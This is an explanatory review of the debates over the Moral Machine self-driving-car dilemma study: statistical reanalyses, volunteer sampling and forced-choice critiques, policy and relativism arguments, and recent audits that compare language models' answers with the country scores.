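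Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalysed the data in a letter to the same journal, using a model that allowed for geographic and linguistic proximity between countries. Such a model gives less weight to agreement between neighbours or countries with related languages, because they are likely to give similar answers anyway. In this analysis, relational mobility no longer predicted answers in Switch or Loop, but it became a stronger predictor in Footbridge.

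In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this might be right. Every experiment they knew of in which endorsing a sacrifice made people look bad had included Footbridge or a similar dilemma, such as whether to smother a crying baby to hide from enemy soldiers. Two studies that used only Switch had found no such effect, though only with North American participants. If pushing someone off a bridge is the only choice that puts friends off, relational mobility should matter only in Footbridge. They noted that this leaves the differences between countries in Switch and Loop unexplained.

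They also pointed out that the two analyses differ in many respects. Claessens and colleagues included countries with fewer than 200 participants, which the original study had left out, so it is unclear how much of the change came from allowing for proximity. Still, two of the three correlations disappeared under a reasonable alternative analysis, even though they were larger than any of the 2018 correlations with national indicators. Other tests of the social explanation have also had mixed results. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* reports that relational mobility was unrelated to how far people justify fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribe-taking and false benefit claims, all of which might put friends off.

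### A separate test of individualism

In 2022 Bago, Kovacs and colleagues published *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, a study of 45 countries that did not rely on visitors to the Moral Machine. They repeated American experiments on whether people judge trolley problems differently when the person acting uses physical force, and when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. They found no strong association between a country's individualism or collectivism and its people's judgements.

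This counts against the idea that individualism broadly influences how people judge sacrifices, but it does not directly contradict the 2018 correlations. The trolley experiments always trade one life for several and vary how the victim dies, so Bago and colleagues tested, among other things, whether individualism alters the combined effect of force and intention. The Moral Machine varies who is on each side and how many, and nobody has to push anyone. Someone who cares a lot about saving more people may still refuse to push a stranger off a bridge, so individualism could be linked to that preference without the link appearing in the trolley judgements. The experiments also do not set young people against old, so they do not test whether collectivistic cultures are more protective of the elderly.

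## Whether the answers show what people in each country value

Awad and colleagues scored countries using answers from people who found the website, not from samples drawn from each country's population, and the questions gave them no option to treat people equally. Comparing countries would cancel out any bias that shifted all 130 scores by the same amount, but not a bias that varied from country to country.

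### Volunteers and their compatriots

Awad and colleagues point out that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been extremely difficult, and running a nine-attribute experiment on each sample close to impossible. They give two reasons to trust the volunteers' answers anyway. The country scores fit established cultural groupings and correlate with economic statistics, and the American results hardly changed when they adjusted them to match the census.

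For this adjustment, Awad and colleagues sorted the Americans who completed the survey into 300 possible combinations of age, gender, income and education. They compared each combination's share of respondents with its share of a Census Bureau sample of 15 million records. If a group made up 2% of the population but 1% of respondents, its answers counted double. Twenty combinations had no respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the census sample. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably, but the other effects changed little and the five strongest stayed in the same order.

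This is fairly good evidence that the American averages don't depend on the surplus of young men. But it relies on the assumption that a 50-year-old woman who played the Moral Machine thinks like women of the same age, income and education who did not. It also cannot validate comparisons between countries. As Awad and colleagues acknowledge, that would require the same analysis for the other 129 countries. The analysis would not work for the smallest samples, because 101 respondents can fill at most about a third of 300 combinations.

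How much visitors differ from their compatriots may also depend on how rich the country is. Suppose the AMCE for sparing lawful pedestrians would be 0.35 in both a rich and a poor country if everyone took part. In the rich country, nearly everyone is online, so the visitors are fairly typical and score 0.35. In the poor country, most visitors are students in the capital, who care less about crossing signals and score 0.31. The gap of 0.04, about one standard deviation between countries, comes entirely from who visited the site. If the same thing happened in other poor countries, the preference would correlate with GDP per capita even if the populations did not differ.

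The correlations with economic statistics rule out meaningless clicking, but they are weaker evidence of national values than they appear, because they could also arise if the kind of person who takes part varies with a country's wealth. Neighbouring countries may also attract similar kinds of visitors, which would help to explain the regional pattern. However, if educated young internet users are more alike across countries than the general populations are, the Moral Machine understates the differences between countries.

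Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, are less worried about self-selection. They note that the site drew many thousands of people from under-represented groups, and that none of the six characteristics in the survey reversed a preference. Their evidence supports the claim that, for example, most kinds of visitors favour the young, but country rankings depend on much smaller differences.

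The visitors' gender is an example. Awad and colleagues report that men were "0.06%" less inclined than women to spare female characters, and Savulescu and colleagues repeat the figure. This is probably a slip, because in a regression on yes-or-no choices a coefficient of 0.06 means 6 percentage points. If so, a country whose visitors were 80% male would spare women 1.2 points less often than one whose visitors were 60% male, even if men had the same preferences in both countries and so did women. Its AMCE would be 2.4 points lower, a little under half the standard deviation between countries.

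Awad and colleagues also suggest treating the website's visitors as the "population of interest", since technology enthusiasts are likely to be the first to use self-driving cars. That is reasonable for a manufacturer studying early customers, but it does not help with explanations based on individualism or the rule of law, which concern whole societies.

### When equal treatment is an option

Bigman and Gray tested whether forced choices hide a preference for equal treatment. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to match each population by age, gender and ethnicity. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. About half the participants had to say which of two groups a self-driving car should kill to save the other. The rest also had a third option, such as to "treat the lives of children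 and elderly people equally".

When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was added as an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. It was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

A forced question can also turn a slight preference into a large majority, as the 87.7% shows. In the Moral Machine, visitors from every country spared women in at most about 65% of cases, because the dilemmas gave them other things to consider, such as the signal and the car's course. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so anyone with even the faintest preference for saving women had a reason to choose them.

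In their reply, Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared. The AMCE makes it possible to put a limit on how many did. Someone who ignores age contributes 0 to the average, and someone who always saves the young contributes 1. If a share *q* of visitors ignore age, then

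AMCE ≤ 1 − *q*

The worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49, so at most 51% of visitors can have ignored age, if each visitor is counted equally. If 80% had ignored age, the AMCE could have been at most 0.20.

Either the visitors were less egalitarian than the people in the 2019 survey, or many people who want cars to ignore age still use it when they have to choose between two pictures. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the gap, since the American AMCE for age is also close to 0.49. A person can consistently oppose age discrimination by cars and still save the child when someone has to die. If many visitors did this, the Moral Machine partly measures how people break ties.

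Awad and colleagues also object to the wording. Only the first two options in the survey mention killing, which makes the third, equal treatment, sound more pleasant. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

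For half the questions, support for equality was between 16 and 27 points lower than in the first study. Awad and colleagues attribute the drop to the new wording, but the second study also used a less representative sample, which may explain part of it. The objection is stronger for law and age than for gender, where almost everyone chose equality under both wordings.

The reply also includes new evidence from the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute, and set how much each should matter. The middle of the age slider, for example, meant no preference between young and old. Among the 585,531 people who used the page, the answers leaned clearly towards saving humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful. The most common setting was no preference between women and men, fit and large people, pedestrians and passengers, and action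 and inaction. It was also no preference for social status, although the same visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas.

The sliders are useful because they let people choose equality without describing it in attractive words. However, they started at positions estimated from each person's earlier choices, which may have nudged people to stay consistent with those choices. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-used one. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found much the same pattern.

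Neither side's evidence tests the differences between countries. The United States and Britain are both in the Western cluster, and even in the same one of its smaller groups, while the slider results combine all countries. If the wish for equality varies, forced choices could put countries in the wrong order:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Want cars to favour the young | 30% | 50% |
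| Want cars to treat ages equally | 70% | 50% |
| Egalitarians who save the young if forced | 80% | 60% |
| Total who save the young if forced | 86% | 80% |

In this invented example, Country A ranks higher for sparing the young, although fewer of its people want cars to favour the young. Slider averages for each country would show whether anything like this happened, but Awad and colleagues did not include them in the reply. The averages would be most interesting for status, the attribute on which choices and slider answers differed most clearly and the one whose country scores correlate with economic inequality.

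### Comparisons with other samples

Asking different people in the same countries is a more direct test. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan through online work platforms. Participants chose whether all driverless cars in a crash should save the most people, save pedestrians, save the occupants, or choose at random between pedestrians and occupants. In Britain 55.3% chose to save the most people, while in Japan 54.6% chose to save pedestrians.

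This fits Japan's results in the Moral Machine, where it ranks last among countries for saving more people and first for saving pedestrians. The survey cannot confirm the two results separately, because a person who chooses pedestrians might care a lot about pedestrians or little about numbers. This evidence is also about Japan, not the Eastern cluster. The cluster does not share Japan's strong preference for pedestrians, although Takaguchi and colleagues write that it does.

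The answers also depended heavily on the situation participants imagined. When asked which car they would buy, 23.4% of the British sample and 56.9% of the Japanese chose one that saves pedestrians. When they imagined a young relative who would often be a pedestrian, these figures rose to 50% and 74.3%. The British figure rose by 27 points, nearly as much as the original 33-point gap between the countries. The countries still differed under every version of the question, so the contrast looks real, although both samples were small and unrepresentative. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that communitarian values might explain the difference, but also mention lower car ownership in Japan and news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers.

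Other surveys are a weaker test. Takaguchi and colleagues list 13 studies of how the public wants cars to handle crashes, including the Moral Machine, and most found support for saving the greatest number. Apart from the Moral Machine, only two compared countries. One was Bigman and Gray's, and the other covered the United States and Denmark, which are both in the Western cluster. The two studies in China had different results. The 60 participants in a virtual-reality experiment favoured saving the most people, whereas a survey of 580 people found no preference between saving the most people and saving the car's occupants. Studies that ask such different questions cannot confirm China's place in a ranking.

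### Whether the results should influence policy

Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know what the public prefers but not to be bound by it. Their main example is Germany, where an ethics commission proposed rules for self-driving cars in 2017. The rules put human life above animal life, as most visitors did, but prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say that a government adopting this prohibition should be ready to explain it and to face a backlash when a car kills a child, but they do not say that Germany should change it. The team also defends this limited role for public opinion in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, calling the contribution of crowdsourced opinion "modest yet valuable".

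Critics think even this gives the results too much authority. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, deny that the experiment can support policy at all. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, objects to programming cars to follow the public's preferences, and accuses Awad and colleagues of making reckless assumptions about morality and the law. Jaques (2019), in *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster*, calls the results "morally monstrous".

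The critics are right that a preference's popularity is not enough to justify making it policy. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between black and white characters. A racial bias in the answers would not mean that people wanted racist cars. Savulescu and colleagues add that policymakers should ignore such a preference, however strong, but also argue that ignoring the public would leave decisions to conflicting moral theories and to philosophers, whose intuitions can be biased too.

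As a compromise, they propose screening public preferences for bias and then comparing them with several ethical theories. Saving more people has strong support, because utilitarians favour it and so would people who did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. None of the theories they consider supports favouring women. Age is harder, since utilitarians would usually save the person with more years ahead, while the German rules forbid it. This seems a sensible way to use the worldwide averages, but it offers less support for using the country rankings, because the screening requires data that represent the whole population.

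Even perfect data on national opinion would not settle whether the right rule differs by country, as Pölzler (2021) explains in *The Relativistic Car*. Suppose most people in one country think a car should spare a boy who is crossing illegally, and most people in another think it should spare an adult who is crossing legally. A moral relativist, who thinks right and wrong depend on a society's beliefs, can say both countries are right, while a universalist has to say at least one is mistaken. Both views are consistent with the same survey result, so the result cannot show which view is correct.

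Awad and colleagues come close to drawing a moral conclusion from people's preferences alone. They write that greater tolerance of illegal crossing in poorer countries "limits the generalizability" of a German rule against sacrificing people who did not create the risk. This follows from their data if they mean that the rule would be less popular elsewhere, but they need relativism or some other moral argument if they mean that it would be less correct.

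A universalist can still accept different rules in different places for practical or democratic reasons. Pölzler notes that cars that follow local opinion might spread faster and save more lives, and that a few manufacturing countries would otherwise impose their moral views on everyone else. However, a local majority might favour discrimination, and "local" could mean a cluster of countries, a single country or a region such as Bavaria.

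Even if relativism were true, some differences in scores would not matter. A car that followed each country's majority would save the younger of two otherwise similar people everywhere. The strength of preferences could change the outcome only when they conflict. China's AMCE for sparing the young is about 0.35, and its high rank on lawfulness suggests an AMCE of around 0.40 for sparing the lawful. Mexico's AMCE for sparing the young is about 0.50, higher than any country's for sparing the lawful. If a car following local opinion had to choose between an elderly man crossing legally and a boy crossing illegally, it might therefore spare the man in China and the boy in Mexico.

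### The country scores as a benchmark for AI

Researchers now also use the country results to judge AI systems. In 2024, Vida and colleagues gave language models 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages and compared their answers with those of the three clusters. Most models' answers differed substantially from those of the human visitors, and Llama 3's answers favored saving fewer people. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, but matching languages to country clusters remains difficult. Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. French therefore counted as Western, although France is in the Southern cluster, and Spanish was the only Southern language.

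In their social-robot audit, published in June 2026, Ng and Kasneci use scores for individual countries instead. They asked four language models whom a robot should help first, for example a group of five failing students or a group of two. The models answered in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. If American visitors to the Moral Machine favored larger groups more strongly than Japanese visitors did, a model should choose the larger group more often in the American version.

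Ng and Kasneci measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each pair of countries:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.086 across 864 pairs, which means that only about 74 more pairs were in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315. All four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are well behind current models, so these results are weak evidence about how current models would do.

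A model can have a low τ and still agree with local preferences, because τ only compares how the model and the human answers rank the countries. Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more people means that it ranks lowest, not that its visitors were indifferent. A model that helped the larger group every time would agree with the majority in all four countries, but its τ would be 0 because every pair of countries would be tied. A model could also get a perfect τ while usually helping the smaller group, as long as it ranked the countries in the same order as the human answers, which would mean helping the smaller group most often in Japan. Ng and Kasneci therefore record separately which group each model favours.

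The only prompting method that consistently improved τ gave the models examples of each country's tendencies, which Ng and Kasneci had written to match the Moral Machine scores. The improvement shows that models can use such hints, but not that they understand the cultures any better. Ng and Kasneci treat the scores as a description of preferences, not a standard of right conduct, and acknowledge the risk of applying scores from fatal crashes to everyday help. Their audit also keeps the forced choice, so the models could not choose to divide a robot tutor's time between the two groups of students, although a tutor could do this in practice.
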